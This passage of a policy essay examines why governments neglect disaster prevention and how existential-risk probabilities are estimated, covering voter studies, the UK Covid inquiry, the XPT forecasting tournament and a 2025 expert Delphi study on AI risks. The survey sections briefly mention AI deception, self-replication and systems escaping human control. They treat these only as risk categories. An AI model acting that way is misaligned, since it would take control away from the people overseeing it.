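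The hope that other countries will pay can't fully explain why the United States hasn't funded Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions, because on their cautious figures it would be worth its cost to Americans alone. Short terms in office can't fully explain it either, because they discourage prevention only if voters don't reward it as soon as a government pays for it. If voters did, politicians would benefit at the next election, however late the disaster came.

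### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested that assumption in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using presidential election results, federal spending and disaster damage for American counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending consisted mostly of payments after a disaster, such as those to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops.

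Because some counties consistently get more storms or favour one party, Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections, adjusting for the national result and the damage the county had suffered. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and money for shared work such as clearing debris made no measurable difference.

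Healy and Malhotra also estimated that an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending was associated with $49.4 million less damage in the next four-year election cycle, or about $7.37 for each dollar. A flood wall keeps working after that, though less well as it ages. With interest at 4% a year and depreciation at 6%, the total benefit is about $15 for each dollar spent, though the standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. This is an average for projects the government had already chosen, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return somewhat less. But even $3 for each dollar is a good investment, and the calculation leaves out any lives saved.

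The word "myopic" in Healy and Malhotra's title can mislead, because voters did not respond more strongly to relief in the year before the election than to relief over three years. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term. Healy and Malhotra infer from this that confusion about which president to thank is not the main problem. The evidence for this is weak, because a levee finished in 2003 may have no visible benefit until the river rises twenty years later.

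Federal budgets shifted in the direction these votes would encourage. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, compared with 5 cents before the 2004 election. Officials at the federal emergency agency told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because public criticism after disasters such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help the victims.

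### Voters who know what a governor did

Election returns show how people voted with the information they had. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters want prevention but don't hear about it. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults, explained the difference between prevention and relief, and asked which the government should put first. Of the respondents, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned prevention, about 30% of respondents had brought it up in their own words, nearly as many as brought up relief.

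The respondents then imagined a governor running for re-election. In one version he had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, and in another he had declined to. Two further versions replaced prevention with relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for him by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

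Hypothetical votes commit people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for real ones. They found eleven proposals for disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals from state legislatures over a similar period. With only eleven proposals, one more defeat would have put prevention below the average. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, when supporters could expect to win.

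The two sets of results are compatible. Presidents hand out relief in front of television cameras, while few people notice when a drain is widened. The survey respondents knew what the governor had done because the researchers told them. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, was unusually visible. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. According to Healy and Malhotra, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in the participating counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

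Publicity could help if voters are uninformed rather than indifferent. Without it, politicians have the same incentive in either case, because they gain nothing from work that voters don't know about. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

None of these results concern technological catastrophe. Floods and fires recur, and most voters have at least seen them on the news. Gilens and colleagues asked about disasters in general and note that support for particular measures can vary dramatically.

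### The wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. By the end of 2023 it had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry, concludes in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country was ill prepared.

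The government had long planned for an influenza pandemic. Officials drew up worst-case scenarios in the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, and key exercises between 2003 and 2018 simulated emergencies. But Hallett found that they had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had learned too little from the exercises. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with a single type of disease. It did not adequately address prevention or the economic and social effects of the response, and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they needed it. They also had no system that they could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

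Some of this fits the incentive explanation. Hallett notes that preparation costs money and that politicians may prefer to deal with the problem in front of them. But much of what she found has little to do with elections. Responsibility for emergency planning was spread across a "labyrinthine" set of institutions. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, and their advisers were prone to groupthink. A minister who had wanted to spend twice as much in 2015 might well have spent it on a better plan for influenza rather than for a different disease. Schelling described a similar mistake in his foreword on Pearl Harbor, in which planners treat a contingency they have not studied as improbable.

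Hallett knew in hindsight which virus had caused the pandemic. An official who had prepared only for a coronavirus would have made the same kind of mistake, and influenza could still cause the next pandemic. Her recommendations allow for this uncertainty. In her statement on the publication of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she calls for a more comprehensive approach to risk assessment and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

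Hallett's claim that the cost of failing to prepare vastly outweighs the cost of preparing is less secure, because it compares the cost of preparation with the damage from a pandemic that has already happened. To decide how much to spend on preparing for the next one, a government also needs to know how likely it is and how much of the damage preparation would prevent. Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the harm.

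### The preparedness paradox

Inquiries of this kind follow disasters, and nobody holds one for a pandemic that was prevented. Suppose a health ministry spends a billion pounds on laboratories and surveillance, catches a new virus early and stops it after forty deaths. The public sees the deaths and the bill, and may well conclude that the ministry overreacted. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look small. Many people now remember the "millennium bug" this way. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and some historians have called the effort an overreaction.

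When little goes wrong, precautions may have worked, or there may have been no danger to begin with. An official who prevents a pandemic can point to the same result as one who wastes a billion pounds, so a voter who gives neither of them credit is being reasonable. Healy and Malhotra could tell useful spending from waste, at least on average, because they had thousands of counties to compare. For a global catastrophe, there is no similar world without the precautions to compare with ours.

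People who live behind a levee may believe that their land can't flood, and build more houses there. The levee then prevents floods for years while the losses from an eventual failure grow.

### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Governments can also create catastrophic risks themselves. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that American regulators often act against private companies whose conduct has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy started the Brookhaven collider after its advisers had estimated one risk of destroying the Earth at no more than about 1 in 10,000, a limit they later revised to 1 in 100,000. Johnson also discusses NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft such as Cassini, which flew past the Earth on its way to Saturn. Critics said that if such a craft burned up in the atmosphere, the plutonium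 could cause millions of cancers.

Johnson, a law professor, thinks that agencies will judge such risks badly because of moral hazard, which arises when one person enjoys the benefit of a decision and others bear much of the risk. His example is Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut who stayed on the upper deck to watch re-entry, although his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch on the deck below. This put the whole crew in more danger, including Mullane, but only he got to enjoy the view.

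The risk to physicists' own lives may not be enough to make them careful about experiments that could destroy the planet. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, a 1-in-10,000 chance of death counts as a loss of $1,420 to each physicist, which is small compared with the benefit of an experiment that could make a career. For the whole American population, the same risk counts as a loss of about $485 billion. An agency can therefore make a decision that is sensible for its staff but terrible for everyone else. Johnson also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who observed that catastrophes are so rare that any one group of managers will probably escape them. Posner says much the same about politicians.

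Outsiders have few ways to intervene. The US government is immune from most lawsuits unless it agrees to be sued. The main law under which it accepts negligence claims only provides compensation after the harm, which is no help if the disaster leaves no survivors. Environmental law requires an agency to study the consequences of a major project and publish the results, but not to change its plans. When opponents of Cassini went to court, the judge ruled that he could check whether NASA had considered the risks but could not "second guess" its expertise.

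Voters and politicians could read the published study and stop the project, but Johnson doubts that they will, largely because such dangers sound like science fiction. He would let judges decide whether the risk is acceptable, since they have no stake in the experiment.

Johnson's argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how often agencies get these decisions wrong, and neither of his two cases ended in disaster. The mistakes Kent found in the physicists' published reassurances are more direct evidence of poor judgement. Johnson's remedy is also difficult because judges would have to evaluate physics that few people understand. If they gave great weight to the size of the alleged harm, anyone who could describe a way for the world to end might delay an experiment for years.

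### The Paradox of Doom

Many campaigners assume that governments would do more if they accepted that the danger was real. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that they might do less. People who may not be alive next year have a reason to enjoy what they have now, and extinction is one more way of not being alive. In the economists' model, M is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, m is the chance that a particular person dies of something else, and b is the birth rate. A purely selfish person values next year's consumption at

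(1 − M) × (1 − m)

times this year's. Someone who cares just as much about descendants multiplies this by 1 + b, because there will be new people to enjoy what the dead cannot. If births exactly balance deaths, everything cancels except 1 − M. Having children makes up for individual death but not for extinction.

If people come to believe that M is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps 61% of its value instead of 95%. All long-term investments then look worse, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that these include investments in preventing extinction.

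The model assumes that the yearly risk is constant and unaffected by spending, and it leaves out all other reasons for impatience. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure will work, because they can then approve it and lower their estimate of M. This exception is broad, since nobody would propose a measure against extinction without claiming that it reduces the risk.

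Part of the paradox still remains. If consumption is constant, humanity's expected future is worth 1/M years under the formula, or 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. A measure that removed all danger for one year would add one year in either case, so it would be worth no more in the more dangerous world. But in Jones's model, doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the best amount to spend. The main reason is that the danger in the model comes once and then passes, so survivors can live out the rest of their lives. Greater danger is therefore a stronger argument for prevention if people expect the danger to end.

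The paradox is a weak explanation of present neglect. Toby Ord's estimates for this century imply a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year. Macroeconomic models typically discount the future by around 5% a year, and Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which individuals discounted it by about 33%. Adding 0.2 percentage points would barely change either rate. Growiec and Prettner also write that governments behave as though the risk of extinction were close to zero, and governments can't be made impatient by a risk they ignore.

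### Why terrorism gets money

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invested heavily in preventing further attacks on passenger jets. Healy and Malhotra's figures show a similar shift in federal preparedness spending. Including grants to fire departments, most of them related to terrorism, this spending doubled from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election. Without those grants, it fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 to 53 cents. Voters generally ignore prevention, but that evidently didn't stop the government from paying to prevent terrorism, and money for floods and earthquakes fell as priorities shifted.

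Healy and Malhotra, who suspect that airlines now get too much attention, point out that airport security is easy to see. Every passenger who takes off her shoes knows that the government is doing something, whether or not it works. Much of the benefit also stays in the country that pays. Friedman's survey suggested another reason, that people see terrorism as unusually unfair and as the government's job to prevent. Hallett's advice to treat pandemics much as Britain treats a threat from a hostile state would give pandemic preparation some of the same appeal.

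Terrorism combines all these features with a recent and shocking attack, so we can't tell from it which of them matters most. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, had no enemy behind it. The next year Californians voted on a plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, mainly to strengthen levees in the Central Valley. Engineers had warned about those levees for some time, and supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The plan won 64% of the vote, with majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the work would not protect. A vivid disaster with no enemy behind it was apparently enough to make people pay for prevention elsewhere.

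Most disasters don't have this effect. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that had suffered more damage did not go on to get significantly more preparedness money. Governments have paid for some asteroid searches without any recent victims, though on a small scale. Even Katrina's effect faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, although the questions differed enough to exaggerate the fall. Earlier, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government had begun a project to improve the city's levees and planned to finish it in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit.

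## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments: where the numbers come from

Writers on human extinction regularly give a percentage for its likelihood, and much of the case that governments neglect civilisational risk depends on those percentages. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood in New Orleans partly from records of earlier storms, but there are no such records for human extinction. Shulman and Thornley, for instance, took their percentages from Toby Ord, who had to rely on his judgement.

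### Estimating what has never happened

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods of producing such figures.

The simplest method is to count past events and assume that they will continue at the same rate, which works fairly well for asteroids. If an event has never happened, a researcher can count smaller events of the same kind and assume how much rarer the larger ones are. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. For example, if attacks killing at least 100 people happen once in ten years, and attacks ten times as deadly are always five times as rare, an attack killing at least 100 million would happen about once in 156,000 years. If attacks ten times as deadly were instead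 ten times as rare, it would happen once in ten million years. The two estimates differ 64-fold because they rest on different assumptions about attacks far larger than any on record.

A researcher can also break an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. Two groups of scientists did this to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, which would require both an infected laboratory worker and a failure of biosecurity. They used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. They disagreed partly over whether old records of laboratory infections still apply now that safety standards have risen.

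Historical records may also be too short to include a rare disaster, and no record could include an event that killed everyone, however likely such events were. Near misses add some information, but somebody has to decide what counts as one. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, ask whether a plane that passes a metre from a building is a near miss, and whether it would still be one at two metres.

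Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. One such analysis estimated, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is from 0.001% to 7%. Rowe and Beard fear that officials who see so wide a range will conclude that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. They think an upper limit as high as 7% is a reason to pay more attention.

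Some philosophers estimate the risk of human extinction without using evidence about particular hazards. According to the "doomsday argument", you are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all the people who will ever live, so the number still to come is probably not enormous. Different versions of the argument give very different results. One gives humanity a less than 2.5% chance of dying out within the next 5,100 years, while another gives it a 20% chance of dying out within the next century.

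Asking people for their opinion is the most common method of estimating civilisational risk. Beard and his colleagues found that about 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. The table gives their ratings of all ten methods.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
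| Pure argument, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (fault trees that allow causes to affect each other) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
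| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal judgements too, as Beard and colleagues acknowledge. They still suggest that the field has so many weak numbers because the best methods are the hardest to use. A climate model takes specialists years to build, while anyone can offer a guess in an afternoon. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have an additional problem with extinction, because no one could collect on a bet that it will happen.

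Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, agrees that better analyses will need large investments. He adds that a probability means little until the analyst specifies how severe the catastrophe is, which matters a great deal for recent surveys about AI.

### Personal estimates and the Oxford poll

In 2003 Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The two figures are compatible because a civilisation can collapse and recover, which Ord would not count as an existential catastrophe. Neither author claimed much precision, and Ord said his estimates for particular risks could easily be three times too high or too low.

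Some published figures were not meant as forecasts. Rowe and Beard report that the engineer Martin Hellman deliberately understated the chance of nuclear war so that more people would take him seriously. They also report that the Stern Review on climate change included a figure for extinction only to help set a discount rate. Readers can't tell this when they find either number in a table of estimates.

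Asking many people can cancel out individual errors, but only if their errors differ. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median answer was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5% from superintelligent AI. Most people who aren't worried about extinction wouldn't attend such a conference, and those who attend may influence each other's views. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The Global Challenges Foundation nevertheless used the poll as its only source for the probability of unknown future risks.

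Multiplying the median answers to survey questions can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, 2% and 10%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 5% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 1% and 9%, and the median of these is 9%.

The research group AI Impacts has drawn on a much larger population, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Beard and his colleagues single out one of its early surveys as an exception to the generally poor standard. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome only where it resulted from human inability to control AI, and their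 median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely through one cause than through all causes together, so the wording probably affected the answers. AI researchers also have no special training in predicting what society will do with the technology.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Beard and his colleagues wanted the field to use more structured methods, especially for AI. One promising source was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which more than 2,000 people forecast world events. Some of them, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than specialists and intelligence analysts. Their advantage shrank considerably when they had to predict more than a year ahead, and as of 2020 no superforecaster had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction.

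The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later they worked in mixed teams and read other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

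It is hard to reward good forecasts about 2100. The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. On distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gave forecasters a reason to think about each other's views, but a forecaster could predict those views perfectly and still be wrong about the future.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities, including the totals reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

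| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The two groups differed most over AI. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was more than seven times the other group's. The ratio was even larger for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which the experts put at 0.35% and the other group at 0.01%.

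Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate, with incentives for sharing good arguments, did not materially move either side. The organisers had hoped it would bring the groups closer together. Some participants later blamed the quality of the debate. One complained that only about a third of the people in his group joined in, and another had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third participant thought the best discussions came late in the tournament. Better discussion might have helped, though probably not enough to close a gap this large.

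The superforecasters and experts disagreed partly about how soon very capable AI would arrive. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they had to assume that AI as capable as people, or able to transform the economy, would exist by 2070. That raised their estimate above 1.5%, still only about half the experts' 3%, even though the experts' figure allowed for the possibility that such AI might not arrive at all. So the groups evidently also disagreed about how dangerous the technology would be.

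Credentials give an official little help in deciding whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The superforecasters' good record comes from questions about the next few months. The experts know much more about the technology, but some chose this career because they were worried about it.

### How the first forecasts turned out

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved.

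Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
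| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four events had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. They were not independent, because anyone who thought AI would improve slowly was likely to be wrong on every test. The superforecasters' record is closer to one large mistake than to four small ones. That mistake bears on their estimate of extinction risk, since they thought the danger would be greater if powerful AI arrived early. But a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics tests could still be right that people will keep control of AI.

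On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Perhaps the experts expected more change from the technologies they study, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

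Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule. A rule that nothing will change does well on most rare events, and it would be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened. Accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's ability to judge such a risk.

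The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people with better short-range scores gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, but the correlations between accuracy and the long-range estimates were all close to zero. This is disappointing because the organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust more. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

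### A hundred billion dollars or a million deaths

A more recent study of the risks from AI used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity is supposed to stop junior panel members from deferring to famous ones.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 214 of the experts completed all three. The project, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, covered 24 risks from AI, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and loss of control. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how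 likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

The experts judged that if organisations and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put both figures at about 12%, and five risks remained above 10%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so each expert may have pictured different policies.

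These percentages are much higher than those from the XPT, where the experts gave AI only a 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Most of the difference is probably due to how each study defined a catastrophe. In the XPT, it had to kill over 800 million people. In the Delphi study, it only had to kill more than a million people, cause more than $100 billion in financial loss, or do intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

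Even within the Delphi study, the financial threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than the one for deaths. At the official American value of a statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, which is about 140 times lower than the death threshold. A cyberattack that cost the world $150 billion would count as catastrophic, although Covid-19 cost the United States alone about a hundred times as much. Saeri and colleagues originally planned a threshold of $10 billion, but raised it after finding that some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that their examples of harm may not be equivalent. TechTarget, a trade publication, nevertheless described the threshold as "deliberately high".

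It would also be wrong to add the risks together, because they can overlap. For example, one AI-designed weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that overall probability.

The figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the XPT reported medians. Recruitment may also have raised the figures. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and many of the other participants volunteered. Saeri and colleagues say that volunteers may be more worried than most experts, and that people who rated only their own specialities may be especially concerned about the risks in those fields. The panel disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

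Rowe and Beard point out that ranking risks requires less accuracy than predicting them. An official might therefore use the Delphi study to decide what to investigate first, even if she doubts all the percentages. But the ranking is uncertain too. Overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, but twentieth in the severity ratings.

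### Counting healthy years

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health measures catastrophes in the same unit as ordinary diseases, the disability-adjusted life-year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global*, the commission compares plausible best and worst scenarios for each threat between 2025 and 2100. The difference between them is the loss that policy could prevent. A threat counts as a major catastrophe if it is likely to cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years by 2100.

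Common Dreams reported in 2026 that the commission names 17 leading threats, including pandemics, climate change, air pollution and childhood malnutrition. The commission says two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century. Its discussion of AI also covers systems that escape human control without anyone intending harm. Before publication, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, which introduces an interview with the commission's co-chair, called malicious AI a "wildcard" beside more familiar threats such as tobacco and obesity.

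This approach lets a health minister compare nuclear war with smoking. It also reduces the extra attention that the most frightening risks get, since a slow loss of health counts as much as a sudden one of the same size. But the two estimates rest on very different evidence. Researchers can follow smokers for decades and count the deaths, whereas for an extinction threat somebody has to estimate a probability, and the expected loss changes in proportion to it.

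*The Lancet* described the likelihood of both extinction threats as "low" in the editorial that accompanied the findings. One reader may take this to mean 5%, while another may take it to mean one in a million. If they then argue about how much to spend, they may not realise they disagree about the risk itself.

### The case against stating a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think putting a probability on human extinction from AI does more harm than describing the risk in vague words. In October 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reissued the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface arguing that today's estimates are no more rigorous. They believe the main effect of such estimates is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

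Narayanan and Kapoor start by asking how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One possibility is to use past experience. An insurer estimates how likely you are to crash your car by looking at people who drive similar cars in the same city, and exactly which drivers she includes doesn't matter much. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

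A forecaster could instead derive the odds from a theory. Sherlock Holmes, in one of their examples, gives exactly two-in-three odds of catching a thief because he has worked out how the thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can similarly calculate the odds of an asteroid impact because they understand gravity. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people will develop AI and respond to it.

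This leaves subjective judgement, and evidence from the XPT supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about it. After two well-informed groups had debated for months, one group's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still more than seven times the other's, and their accuracy on short-range questions gives no reason to prefer either. TechTarget's report on the Delphi study illustrates the problem that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. It said the study "puts hard numbers behind a warning", although Saeri and colleagues had written that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

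AI as Normal Technology also gives a political reason for caution about such estimates. A democratic government owes an explanation to people whose freedom it limits, and "an expert thinks the risk is 10%" is a poor one if the expert can't justify the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of restrictions on releasing AI models that anyone can download, which would burden companies and researchers. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's other projects.

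Defenders of the estimates reply that decision makers who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose an official rejects a $20 million programme that would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If she cares only about expected loss and believes these figures, she is acting as though the disaster has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of happening. If she wrote that figure down, a colleague could at least ask where it came from. Beard and his colleagues similarly argue that governments have to rank dangers and trade them off against each other, and can't do this without some estimate of their size.

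This reply is right that doing nothing needs a justification too. But the official may have rejected the programme because she doubted that it would work, or because she thought it unfair to the people who would bear the cost. In either case, we can't infer from her decision what she thinks the probability is. And even if every decision does imply a limit on the probability, a forecaster's 3% isn't necessarily a better guide than her own hunch. Rowe and Beard warn that an overconfident estimate can lead to a worse result than no estimate.

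The best argument for explicit numbers comes from the XPT's short-range questions. Superforecasters gave definite probabilities for AI's progress in mathematics, so we know that they underestimated it. If they had only said that a gold medal was "unlikely", they could have claimed afterwards that unlikely things sometimes happen. Short-range forecasts improve when people have to write them down and compare them with the results, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to them. Forecasters cannot learn in the same way from a forecast of extinction by 2100.

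Their objection is strongest against policies that force people to give something up, and much weaker against funding research or checking orders of synthetic DNA, which restrict few people and may be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. The objection applies beyond AI. Two groups of scientists disagreed by a factor of ten million about the danger from influenza research, but governments still have to decide whether to allow the research.

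### When a tenfold disagreement matters

The gap between experts and superforecasters should change a decision only if the level of risk that would justify acting lies between their estimates. Experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.4%. Both groups should therefore support a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%. If it is worth taking only above 1%, experts should support it and superforecasters should reject it. If it is worth taking only above 10%, both should reject it, though an official who hears them arguing about extinction may not realise that they agree on what to do.

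The choice between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates can determine whether AI extinction passes the Lancet Commission's threshold of a billion healthy years. Suppose that extinction would deprive eight billion people of an average of 40 healthy years each, or 320 billion in total. The expected loss is about 1.3 billion years at the superforecasters' probability of 0.4%, and 9.6 billion at the experts' 3%. The commission counts only the loss that policy could prevent. If governments could remove all of the danger, both figures would pass the threshold. If they could remove only half, the superforecasters' figure would fall to 0.64 billion and miss it, while the experts' figure would still pass at 4.8 billion.

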